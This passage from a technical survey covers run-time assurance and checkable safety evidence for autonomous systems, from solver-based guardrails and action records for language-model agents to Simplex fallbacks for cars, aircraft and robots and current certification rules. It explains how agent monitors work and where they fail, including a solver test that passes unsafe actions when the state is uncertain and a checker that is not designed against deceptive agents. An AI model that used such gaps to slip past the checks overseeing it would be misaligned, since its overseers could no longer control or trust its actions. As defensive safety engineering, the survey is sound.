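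Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, remove the need for the agent to find a proof. The agent describes its action in a fixed format, and an ordinary program translates the description into a logical formula. The Z3 solver, which also tested the lemma about LiDAR points, then decides whether the action may run. The solver looks for values that satisfy this formula:

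(current state) ∧ (effect of the action) ∧ (safety rules)

The system runs an action if its formula can be satisfied and blocks it if the formula contradicts itself. In one test, an agent may transfer at most 500 euros in total. After two transfers of 200 euros, a third would bring the total to 600. The formula would then require 600 to be at most 500, which is impossible, so the system blocks the third transfer. A rule applied to each transfer separately would allow all three.

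This test checks whether *some* possible outcome is safe, whereas the Airlock requires *every* possible outcome to be safe. The two conditions are equivalent if the system knows the current state completely and each action has exactly one result, because only one outcome is then possible. Wu and colleagues make both assumptions, which their safety proof needs for the step from "the formula has a solution" to "the next state is safe".

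The two conditions can give different results when part of the state is unknown. The table shows the results of applying both to the final total for the 1,000-euro room, with 900 euros of the 2,000-euro budget already committed.

| What the solver looks for | Fee is 40 euros | Fee is 150 euros | Fee is between 0 and 150 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total within budget; if it finds one, the booking runs | Finds 1,940: run | Finds none: block | Finds 1,900: run |
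| A total over budget; if it finds one, the system blocks the booking | Finds none: run | Finds 2,050: block | Finds 2,050: block |

When the fee is uncertain, the solver can satisfy the first test by choosing a fee of zero, even though the booking service sets the real fee, which may be 150 euros. Finding one safe outcome is therefore not enough when the state is only partly known. A safe system has to use the second test, which replaces "safety rules" in the formula with "a violation of the safety rules", and run the action only if the formula has no solution.

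The second test has a gap too. If the recorded state contradicts itself, the formula has no solutions, so the solver finds no violation and the action passes. The system must therefore also confirm that the action has at least one outcome in every possible state. The two requirements match the two halves of the Airlock's statement.

ModelPlex's monitor for noisy sensors also checks only whether *at least one* explanation fits the readings. The state an agent acts on is often uncertain too. For example, if two people share an account, one may make a payment after the agent has read the balance. A model in which only the agent's actions change the state omits this possibility.

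Wu and colleagues ran the transfer scenario with six language models, one of which produced no valid runs. With the other five, the solver made the right decision every time. Rules that looked at one action at a time were right in 50% of cases for four of the models and 98.3% for the fifth. A language model acting as judge was right in 43.3% to 100% of cases. The solver took 0.44 ms per decision on average and the judge about 15 seconds, although the solver's figure leaves out the time the agent spent writing its request. The experiments don't test partly known states.

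The perfect score shows only that the program applies its rules correctly, because the solver enforces the same rules that define a correct decision in this scenario. The paper describes the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical measure of security. It also acknowledges that if the designers leave out an important rule, an agent can do harm while satisfying all the others, which is the problem of adequacy again. According to the paper, the method suits a short list of absolute prohibitions better than broad business rules.

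### Recording an assumption without checking it

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses "proof" more loosely, to mean a collection of records about an action. The certificate is built up at five checkpoints.

1. The system decides whether to allow the action, simulate it first, ask a person or block it.
2. It opens a record for the action.
3. It records the assumptions behind the action, meaning what the agent's software believed, expected or depended on.
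4. If the rules require approval, it waits for a person to decide.
5. It records the result and the supporting evidence.

Li and colleagues found that engineers rarely make their assumptions explicit. The third step does this, but it doesn't test whether the assumptions are true. If the agent's software records "the booking is confirmed" at 12:06, after the hotel has cancelled, the certificate contains a false assumption and the system may still allow the action. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly write that such evidence supports accountability but isn't a checked derivation.

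The records are still useful after something goes wrong. For example, an investigator can see that the mistake came from relying on an old confirmation, not from the rule the agent applied. The system can also replay a decision by recalculating the risk and comparing the result with the original. This reveals missing evidence and later changes to the rules, but not an assumption that was false from the start, because the replay uses the same assumption.

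Wang also requires the certificate to record whether an approval could have stopped the action. Some software can pause an action until a person agrees, while other software reports an action only after it has happened. An approval record is much weaker evidence in the second case.

Wang tested the design on 24 scenarios in each of four kinds of agent software, for a total of 96 cases. The system chose the expected response in all 96, compared with 56 for a set of fixed rules and 36 for a single risk score. Without information about where an action sends data and whose account it uses, the system chose the expected response in 84 cases. None of the reported variations removed the assumption step, so the experiment provides no evidence that recording assumptions improves decisions.

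The results are also hard to check independently because Wang, who works for the company Ond Holdings, withholds the scenarios and exact thresholds. On average, the certificates contained only 51.6% of the records that the system expected from the software running the actions, partly because some of that software reports only afterwards, so an investigator would often have an incomplete account of what happened.

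### Checking the action as written

Some of an agent's assumptions about its surroundings are simple enough to check without a contract or a record of beliefs. When an agent runs a command, it assumes that the program exists on the computer, and when it edits a file, it assumes that the text is still where the agent last saw it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well small programs can check such assumptions just before an agent acts.

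The first experiment used 9,930 commands for 482 tools installed on the test computer. One fifth were valid. The rest named a program that didn't exist, contained a syntax error or used an option the program didn't have. The checker used the computer's command interpreter to check the syntax, looked for the program, and compared the options with those in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A typical check took 2.55 ms once the checker had read the help text.

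The tests for syntax and for the program's existence caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms, because they examine the computer directly. All the false alarms came from the comparison with the help text, which the checker sometimes read incompletely. When the checker gave no verdict on one ambiguous form of option, the false-alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the checker still caught as many invalid commands.

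False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most commands are probably valid. If 50 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the original checker would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact tests, and treating a doubtful option as a warning.

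The second experiment was on edits to program files. An agent can write "replace lines 40 to 52", or it can quote the old text and supply the new text. Line numbers carry no evidence that the file is unchanged, so if someone has added a line near the top, the edit replaces the wrong lines without raising an error. A quotation works like a small certificate, since the editing program can compare it with the file and reject the edit if the text doesn't match.

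Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 files, deliberately changing some of the files first. When the text had shifted by one line, edits that located it by line number damaged the file without an error in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never did this if the editing program rejected quotations that matched more than one place. When the program took the first match instead, about 2% of the edits went to the wrong place without an error. Edits that identified a function by name replaced a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files.

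The checker examines only whether an action can take effect as written. It would accept a valid command that deletes the wrong folder, or an edit that changes the intended lines but introduces a bug. The method is also meant for agents that make mistakes, not ones that try to deceive the checker.

Exact matching was safe but rejected many edits that would have been correct. In the altered files, only 17.6% of edits succeeded, because a change in indentation was enough to break the match. Ignoring differences in spacing raised the figure to 57.1% without causing any silent errors. Approximate matching raised it to 97.7%, but 2.3% of the edits then went to the wrong place, and that share rose to 39.3% when an edit changed several places. Althoubi's editing program accepts an approximate match only after further checks and refuses the edit when the match is uncertain. It made one silent error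 in 8,320 trials. The agent can recover from a refusal by reading the file again and sending a new edit, but a silent error gives it no sign that anything needs correcting.

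## What should a system do when its evidence is missing or rejected?

A refused edit usually only delays a software agent, but a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in a tenth of a second. The car's designers must therefore decide in advance what it does when the checker rejects a certificate or no certificate arrives.

The car can sometimes keep driving briefly after a certificate is missing or rejected. Suppose the last accepted certificate showed 70 m of clear road. The car needs 50 m to react and stop, so it can drive another 20 m, which takes one second, before the fallback has to take over. If the controller sends ten certificates a second, it has about ten more attempts to get one accepted. This assumes that nothing enters the 70 m in the meantime. If the last accepted certificate showed only 50 m, the fallback has to take over immediately.

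### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller with a simple verified one and gives a general rule for when to switch to the simple one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, one slow but verified and the other fast but too complex to verify. The fast program runs first and may only rearrange the items. A small checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct even if the fast program has many errors.

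Nobody can check a steering command as completely as a sorted list, so Simplex lets a command run if the simple controller could still recover afterwards. The states from which it can recover form the *recovery region*, which is smaller than the set of states that currently meet the safety requirement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can keep from crashing.

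The car needs 40 m to brake from 20 m/s on a dry road and 10 m to react. If the check runs ten times a second, the car also travels 2 m between checks. The check that triggers the switch therefore has to fail when the gap is below 52 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as shrinking the recovery region by a margin that depends on the length of a time step and how fast the state can change. If the unverified controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, the limit would rise to about 53.4 m, because the car would have to stop from 20.3 m/s.

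A recovery region that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the system switch away from the better controller unnecessarily. Engineers can compute the region in advance, which makes the check fast, but for complex systems the result is often much smaller than the true region. The system can instead simulate the fallback from its current state. Hobbs and colleagues note that this adapts more easily to new conditions, but that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

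Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They compute recovery regions in advance for different ranges of conditions, and the running system uses these to construct a region for its current situation. It can also choose among several fallback controllers. They tested the method on a wheeled robot with a learned controller. The switching decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than 10% of the time between control steps.

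Engineers can also derive the switching rule from assume-guarantee contracts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does this one component at a time, using each component's assumptions about its environment, which avoids analysing every combination of the components' states.

### The fallback has assumptions of its own

Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the controller runs on time, and that it works despite the faults they have allowed for. The last condition can fail when the environment changes. On the wet road, the car brakes at only 3 m/s² and needs 77 m to stop. If its switch still uses the dry-road limit of 52 m, the car will crash even though the verified fallback brakes correctly.

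In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha make the same point about physical faults, which can change how a system responds to commands so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Rejected evidence about grip is especially serious because it undermines both the normal controller and the braking that should replace it. Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating the recovery region with weaker assumptions than they use for normal driving, such as 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², though the car then has to keep a longer gap.

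The car also needs a safe place to stop. On an empty road it can wait where it is, but in a tunnel it may block the traffic behind it or strand its passengers in smoke. Suppose a car 4 m long approaches a level crossing 12 m wide at 10 m/s and needs 15 m to react and stop. If the fallback takes over when the front of the car is less than 15 m before the crossing or less than 1 m onto it, the car stops at least partly on the crossing. The car takes 1.6 s to cover this 16 m stretch. If its evidence fails there, driving across may be safer, but only if there is room on the other side. The checker should therefore require evidence of that room while the car can still stop before the crossing.

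An aeroplane can't stop in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks in which fixed-wing aircraft fly in circles and spacecraft enter a safe orbit. The circle must be clear of terrain and other aircraft, and the aeroplane needs enough fuel to keep flying it.

Some fighter aircraft have a fallback system that pulls up automatically when a crash into the ground is imminent. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to NASA slides written after the system reached the F-35 in late 2019, it had saved nine lives. Pulling up works only if the engine and control surfaces still respond and the system can locate the ground.

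A fallback that avoids a collision can still make the journey impossible to finish. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore describes a framework that checks whether a high-level command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

### What false rejections cost

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to tolerate safe actions, which is harder when it checks certificates often. A car that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. If the checker wrongly rejects one good certificate in a million, and every rejection triggers the fallback, the car brakes needlessly about once in 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would brake needlessly about 360 times a day.

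These figures are averages and hold even if the errors aren't independent. If false rejections come in bursts, for example when the sun shines into the camera, the car has fewer but longer interventions.

Needless braking can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes, and another car is following 15 m behind at the same speed. The second car can brake equally hard, but its driver takes 1 s to react. It travels 20 m before it starts braking, 5 m more than the gap, so the cars collide. NASA slides on automatic collision avoidance list both avoiding collisions and "Do Not Impede the Pilot" as requirements.

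Designers can also help the complex main controller avoid reaching the switching limit. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design, Neural Simplex, passes limited information from the safe controller to the main controller to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

### Waiting for more than one rejection

A system can ignore an isolated rejection and act only when several checks fail. The table compares three rules for a car travelling at 20 m/s with ten checks a second. It assumes that the checker rejects one good certificate in 1,000 and 90% of bad ones, and that its errors are independent.

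| When the fallback takes over | Average time between needless interventions | Shortest extra distance before it acts | Chance that it reacts to a real danger within three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one rejection | 100 seconds | 0 m | 99.9% |
| After two rejections in the last three checks | 14 hours | 2 m | 97% |
| After three rejections in a row | 28,000 hours | 4 m | 73% |

Waiting for three rejections nearly eliminates needless braking, but it raises the minimum gap from 52 m to 56 m, and detecting a real danger often takes more than three checks. The car has room to wait if the last accepted certificate showed enough extra clear road, but if a pedestrian has just stepped out, the delay uses up distance the car needs for braking.

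The 28,000-hour figure also depends on false rejections being independent, which is unlikely for successive images of the same scene. At one false rejection per 1,000 checks, the car has 36 an hour. If one in 100 of these starts a run of at least three because of glare, the car brakes needlessly about once every three hours. Using more frames helps against random noise but not against a dirty lens, which affects every frame.

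Designers face a similar choice about when the fallback should return control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *latched* systems, which keep the fallback in control until a stated release condition is met, from *unlatched* ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe state. An unlatched car near the safety limit might alternate between braking and accelerating, while a latched one avoids this but may stay stopped after the danger has passed.

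### Choosing a weaker guarantee

A car that loses some of its evidence may still have enough to justify driving more slowly. *Conditional safety certificates* define such fallback options in advance. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them for systems that connect to each other during operation. Engineers write several guarantees and state what each one requires from other systems and from run-time evidence. The running system then selects the strongest guarantee whose requirements it can meet. The next table applies this idea to the car.

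| What the evidence shows | Permitted speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m of clear road and braking of at least 5 m/s² | 20 m/s | 50 m |
| 50 m of clear road and braking of at least 3 m/s² | 15 m/s | 45 m |
| 20 m of clear road and braking of at least 3 m/s² | 9 m/s | 18 m |
| No clear road | The car must stop | No guarantee |

Changing from one guarantee to another takes time and space. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 50 m of clear road when it learns that it can brake at only 3 m/s². The second guarantee doesn't apply until the car has slowed to 15 m/s. The car needs 10 m to react and 29 m to slow to that speed, which leaves 11 m of clear road, but stopping takes another 37.5 m. It would need 77 m of clear road to make the change safely. Keeping that distance all the time would remove much of the advantage of the first guarantee, so the car needs early warning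 that the grip is falling.

The KARYON project, which designed an architecture for cooperating vehicles, used a similar scheme. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems* (Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino) describes its *safety kernel*, a small program that selects a *level of service* for each function. For example, a car may keep a shorter distance from the vehicle in front only while the validity score of its sensor data is above 70. If the score falls to 70 or below, the kernel selects a lower level that requires a longer distance.

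The kernel also checks whether data arrive on time. It changes an input's status to "timely" or "non-timely" only after a set number of consecutive successes or failures, so the status doesn't switch back and forth after every late message. In tests, evaluating 100 simple rules took at most 0.3 ms on a Raspberry Pi and about 6 ms on a processor built from reconfigurable hardware. The car travels 12 cm in 6 ms at 20 m/s.

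The design assumes that every function can always run at its lowest level, so the parts used at that level must be reliable. The score of 70 also needs supporting evidence, because a score that stays high in fog would keep the car at the shorter distance. If the kernel's own assumptions fail, for example because it receives more messages than it can process, Casimiro and colleagues say that nobody can generally guarantee an adequate response. They recall that the Apollo 11 crew deliberately disregarded several overload alarms while landing on the Moon.

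### An aircraft that slows down before it stops

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors that Collins Aerospace built for an aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. The monitors could command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled an aircraft that taxis the same way, but their monitor could only abort the run.

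Halving the aircraft's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. It also gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates before the aircraft leaves the taxiway, so the aircraft may not have to stop and risk blocking a runway.

The monitors estimated the aircraft's position in three ways:

- The preferred monitor calculated sideways movement from GPS velocity.
- Another used conventional image processing to find the centre line. It took over when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
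- When neither was available, an inertial monitor calculated the position from measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate.

A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence. A separate monitor compared the network's camera images with its training data, and the result helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing. The team used formal specifications to generate the selector and the program that issued the orders, with proofs of correctness.

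The team tested the system with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to guide the aircraft at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs but no overall success rate or count of needless stops, so the tests show that the system can respond to a poor network but not how reliably it does so.

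Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. The taxiing task suited this approach because conventional methods could estimate the same position. But the image-processing monitor relied on a camera, like the network, so fog could affect both while GPS was unavailable.

The project's next task was collision avoidance in the air. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a September 2022 paper by Cofer and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann at NASA, also develops monitoring for a network that guides an aircraft along a runway.

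### A verified stop for an inspection robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a simpler fallback for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate program triggers a stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. An intermediate program then replaces every movement command with zero velocity.

A model checker verified that whenever the stopping program has the belief that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually has the belief that the robot has stopped. The program adds this second belief itself after sending the stop command, so the proof establishes little about the robot's movement. If the wheels slid, the proof would still be valid even though the belief would be false.

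"Eventually" also sets no deadline, because the model checker can't express one. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers the whole 5 cm in 0.1 s, so the stopping rule works only at low speed or if the robot reacts very quickly. The rule also assumes that distances are measured from the robot's edge, but a LiDAR measures them from its own position.

A second tool verified a model of the intermediate program by proving three statements, one for each of its operations. Together they show that a stop request replaces all movement commands and that commands otherwise pass through unchanged. In this model, a stop request stays in force until a message cancels it. Benjumea and colleagues write that the real robot instead resumes when stop signals cease, a rule their proof doesn't cover.

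In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. It came too close to walls and objects so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software, but the safety program still intervened several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into unexpected places, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit, but the researchers don't report how many tests they ran.

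The navigation software and the safety program shared a computer and a LiDAR, so one sensor fault could give both bad data. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two programs in a final version. They also caution that stopping near a hazard may not be safe. At a nuclear site, for example, a robot that stops beside a strong radiation source may need a second fallback that moves it away, and that movement would need its own evidence of a clear path.

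## Do standards or laws require evidence about operating conditions?

The designers of the nuclear inspection robot chose which conditions it would check. An airliner or a driverless car also needs approval from an authority, which can demand evidence. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines *certification* as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and describes it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Certification in this sense is a decision by people, unlike a certificate such as the LiDAR one, which is a data object that a program checks.

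### Why certifying a system once may not be enough

Traditionally, an authority examines the finished software, its intended setting and all the evidence before anyone uses the system. In *Runtime Certification?*, Rushby (2008) argued that this doesn't suit systems that are assembled only at installation or startup, or systems that change their own functions while running. Even software that never changes can become unsafe as its environment changes. He expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failures in certified software.

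He also criticized certification based on fixed standards. DO-178B, then the standard for airborne software, prescribed how to develop and test programs but left the reasons for each test largely implicit. Rushby preferred an *assurance case*, which sets out the claims about a system, the evidence and the argument that connects them. When the claims concern safety, it is called a safety case. He suggested writing parts of the argument as theorems:

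A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that engineers can prove the requirement R from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S. For the braking car, A₁ might concern the road's grip, A₂ the controller's reaction time, and R the stopping distance. Once engineers have listed the assumptions, they can look for evidence for each one, ask what happens if it is false and, where possible, generate a monitor for it.

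Rushby proposed monitoring three things during operation: the assumptions, departures from the behaviour that engineers recorded in tests, and safety properties taken from the upper levels of the assurance case. The results would count as evidence for certification, so part of certification would take place while the system runs. He wanted this to supplement approval before use.

He took the safety properties from the upper levels because detailed software requirements can themselves be wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and both had known faults. The one the system rated healthier gave correct commands but couldn't send them to the pumps. The backup didn't take over because the computers hadn't reported that both had failed.

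Rushby blamed faulty requirements, so a monitor that compared the software with its detailed requirements would have missed the problem. A monitor could instead check that the pumps run at least once an hour, or that the tanks feeding the engines never fall below a minimum level. His paper outlines this approach but does not test it on a working system.

### Approving one use at a time

Under *dynamic certification*, an authority approves a system for particular uses in particular settings, and revises those approvals as evidence accumulates. Proponents compare this to drug regulation, where regulators may first approve a medicine for limited use under close supervision.

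The proposed testing has three stages. Engineers begin with models and laboratory tests, then try the system in controlled real settings, where they seek out difficult conditions. Finally, they deploy it for its approved uses and monitor it. They can return to an earlier stage whenever the evidence contradicts the model.

The proponents give the example of a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its radio connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is below. In their model, the drone loses its connection with probability p₁ at each step and regains it with probability p₂. If the designers assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, the drone completes its delivery without landing on the robot at least about 93% of the time. If tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers recalculate, and the authority might then approve the drone only for places where p₁ is at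 most 0.15.

That limit is an environmental assumption that engineers can test by measuring how often drones lose their connection. In a city with safe landing places on rooftops, the designers can find a strategy that succeeds whatever the two probabilities are, though the drone may have to wait on a roof for a very long time. These results all come from a simplified grid model, so they illustrate the procedure but don't show that a regulator could carry it out.

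### An assurance case that changes with the system

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. For each claim in the assurance case that depends on run-time evidence, engineers record which monitor checks it. If that monitor reports a violation, or if confidence in the claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened. Engineers then repeat the proof, run simulations or review the claim by hand. They follow a similar procedure after a software update.

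So far the team has built only the design stage, which it demonstrated on an example in which a robot patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops when it becomes critical. The team used a model checker to confirm that the safety controller's 209-state model never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same events. It also wrote a program that turns the results of a second model checker into an assurance argument and regenerates the argument whenever the list of properties changes. The team still inserts the labels for monitors by hand and leaves the monitors themselves to future work.

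Automatic regeneration can't detect a property that someone has written incorrectly. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always switches the robot to its slower Caution mode. But the printed formula requires every mission to include a moment when radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in Caution mode. In the published model, the robot makes at most four moves and has about an 8% chance of finding warning-level radiation on each. At least 70% of missions therefore violate the formula, even if the robot always responds correctly. The formula should apply only when a warning occurs, but the program would copy it into the assurance case whether or not it was correct.

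*ACCESS* (2024) describes a step towards the missing run-time stage for an autonomous underwater vehicle. The vehicle's assurance case includes a claim about sensor reliability. During operation, sensor readings update a model, and software uses the model to re-evaluate this claim, so a random hardware fault can change the result.

### What the rules ask for in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for the first global rules on fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different agreements.

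One version, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months, so it is still pending. The other version is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

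Under the rules, manufacturers must have a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after sale. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark, but does not favour any one method.

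The safety case has to describe the operational design domain, including how its conditions depend on each other. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal to clarify that these dependencies also apply to particular values. For example, a car's domain might include 20 m/s on a dry road but only 15 m/s on a wet one. Guidelines that the same forum issued in 2024 recommend that a driving system recognize the conditions and boundaries of its domain, which requires a monitor as well as a written description.

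According to wording listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules also require data from the vehicle's recorder to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. An independent program could extract the times when someone switched the driving system on or off. But these entries do not show whether the road had the grip that the stopping proof assumed.

A mandatory Chinese standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if a car relies on a person to take over and that person fails to respond, the standard requires the car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre. This requirement covers the fallback but not the evidence that triggers it.

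UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case. It adds *safety performance indicators*, which compare measurements with thresholds to test whether claims in the safety case remain true. For example, a safety case might claim that the car decelerates at less than 5 m/s² in at most one hard stop in 10,000. If a fleet makes 60,000 hard stops in a month, the claim allows an average of at most 6 such failures. If there are 15, the manufacturer has evidence against the claim and has to revise the design, the domain or the argument. But the indicator doesn't show when an individual car has just reached a wet road.

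The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex to verify by conventional means. It relies on an in-flight monitor and a recovery function, as in the Simplex architecture. In its broader 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the operational design domain, monitor whether inputs stay within it and record data for assessing safety in service.

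| Document | Status | What it asks for about operating conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | One version pending, the other for countries to adopt | A written description in a safety case, monitoring and records |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | A safety case and indicators measured in use |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard | A run-time monitor and a recovery function |
| EASA guidance | Guidance for applicants | A written description, a monitor and records |

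UL 4600, ASTM F3269 and the EASA guidance don't require a certificate that a separate program can check. The UN forum's session reports and the summaries of its rules mention no such requirement either. The draft guidance on the UN rules is unlikely to change this, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes it as adding no new obligations.

Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have also asked developers to keep their evidence up to date. In a 2024 paper on AI in nuclear applications, cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues, they call for assurance throughout a system's life and for safety documents that change with the system. The robot framework is one attempt to meet these expectations.

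In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check, and that most standards said little about autonomy or uncertainty. The newer documents address both directly, but people still have to judge whether a manufacturer's argument is good enough.

### The case for requiring certificates

Neither Rushby nor Fisher and colleagues call for a law that requires machine-checkable certificates, but their arguments bear on whether one would be useful.

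Requiring certificates could make independent review easier. Rushby complains that under DO-178B it isn't clear what a prescribed test is supposed to establish. The same test result might support a claim that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were good or that the program had no unintended functions. A certificate, by contrast, has to state its claim precisely enough for a program to check it. A regulator could also run the checker without understanding the manufacturer's neural network.

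Certificates could help establish responsibility after an accident. Fisher and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as it did. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit has a different fault from one that speeds to avoid a crash. If the car on the wet road had to store its certificates, an investigator could see whether it had any evidence of grip, whether a sensor had supplied a false reading or whether the checker had used the wrong limit. With a record of who is responsible for each assumption, as Ciliberto and colleagues propose, the investigator would also know whom to ask.

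Automated checks might also reduce the work of keeping a safety case up to date. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a review that found this work largely manual, costly and prone to error. Their program removes some of the copying, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

### The case against

One drawback of a strict mandate is that it would exclude cars run by a single network, which, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledged, have nothing to put in a certificate. NHTSA has not taken a position on certificates, but it asked for comments on whether the draft global rules are technically feasible and how they might affect innovation.

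A law might also fix a format before engineers know which one works. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), Rushby argues that standards work well in conservative fields, where they can draw on long experience, and probably less well where innovation is faster. He also argues in his 2008 paper that they can discourage new methods of assurance. The LiDAR specification illustrates the risk because it accepts a certificate with no readings. Engineers can easily correct this in a prototype, but if a law had prescribed the format, every car might have the same flaw until legislators amended the law.

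Compliance can also create false confidence. Rushby cites critics of DO-178B who argue that it establishes whether software matches its requirements, not whether the aircraft is safe. A valid certificate has the same limitation when it omits an important assumption. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA similarly cautions that the UN rules are the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

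Requiring a system to respond to every failed check could itself cause accidents. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to regain control when their displays went blank. The software had rejected a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the system, but the reading was correct. Rushby uses the case to show that responding to a suspected fault can be more dangerous than the fault.

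He also regards certification as ultimately a human judgement that perhaps should not become fully mechanical. But he doesn't think this is a reason to abandon formal proof. Doubts about a system's safety usually concern facts that nobody knows yet, and engineers can write these into the theorem as assumptions.

Regulators could adopt a narrower rule that requires manufacturers to list their assumptions in a machine-readable format, monitor those that can be observed and record every violation, without prescribing the form of the proof. The objections about cost and setting formats too early are weaker against such a rule. It would extend existing duties, since the UN rules already require a safety case and monitoring after sale. People would still have to judge whether the list was complete.

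## Which assumptions cannot be checked while the system runs?

A rule that requires manufacturers to monitor every observable assumption doesn't cover those that a running system can't observe. These are hard to check for several reasons.

| Why the assumption is hard to check | Example | Best available reply |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns the future | A gap in traffic will always eventually appear | Set a deadline |
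| Only an action that the car hasn't taken would test it | The car can brake at 5 m/s² | Indirect estimates, short test braking and cautious limits |
| Sensors can't detect the relevant fact | Nobody is standing behind the parked van | Reason from a model, or drive as if someone is there |
| Nobody represented the condition | No side wind, in a model without wind | Look for unexpected measurements and unfamiliar data |
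| It concerns the frequency of a rare event | Fewer than one death per 100 million miles | Count related events that happen more often |

### Assumptions about the future

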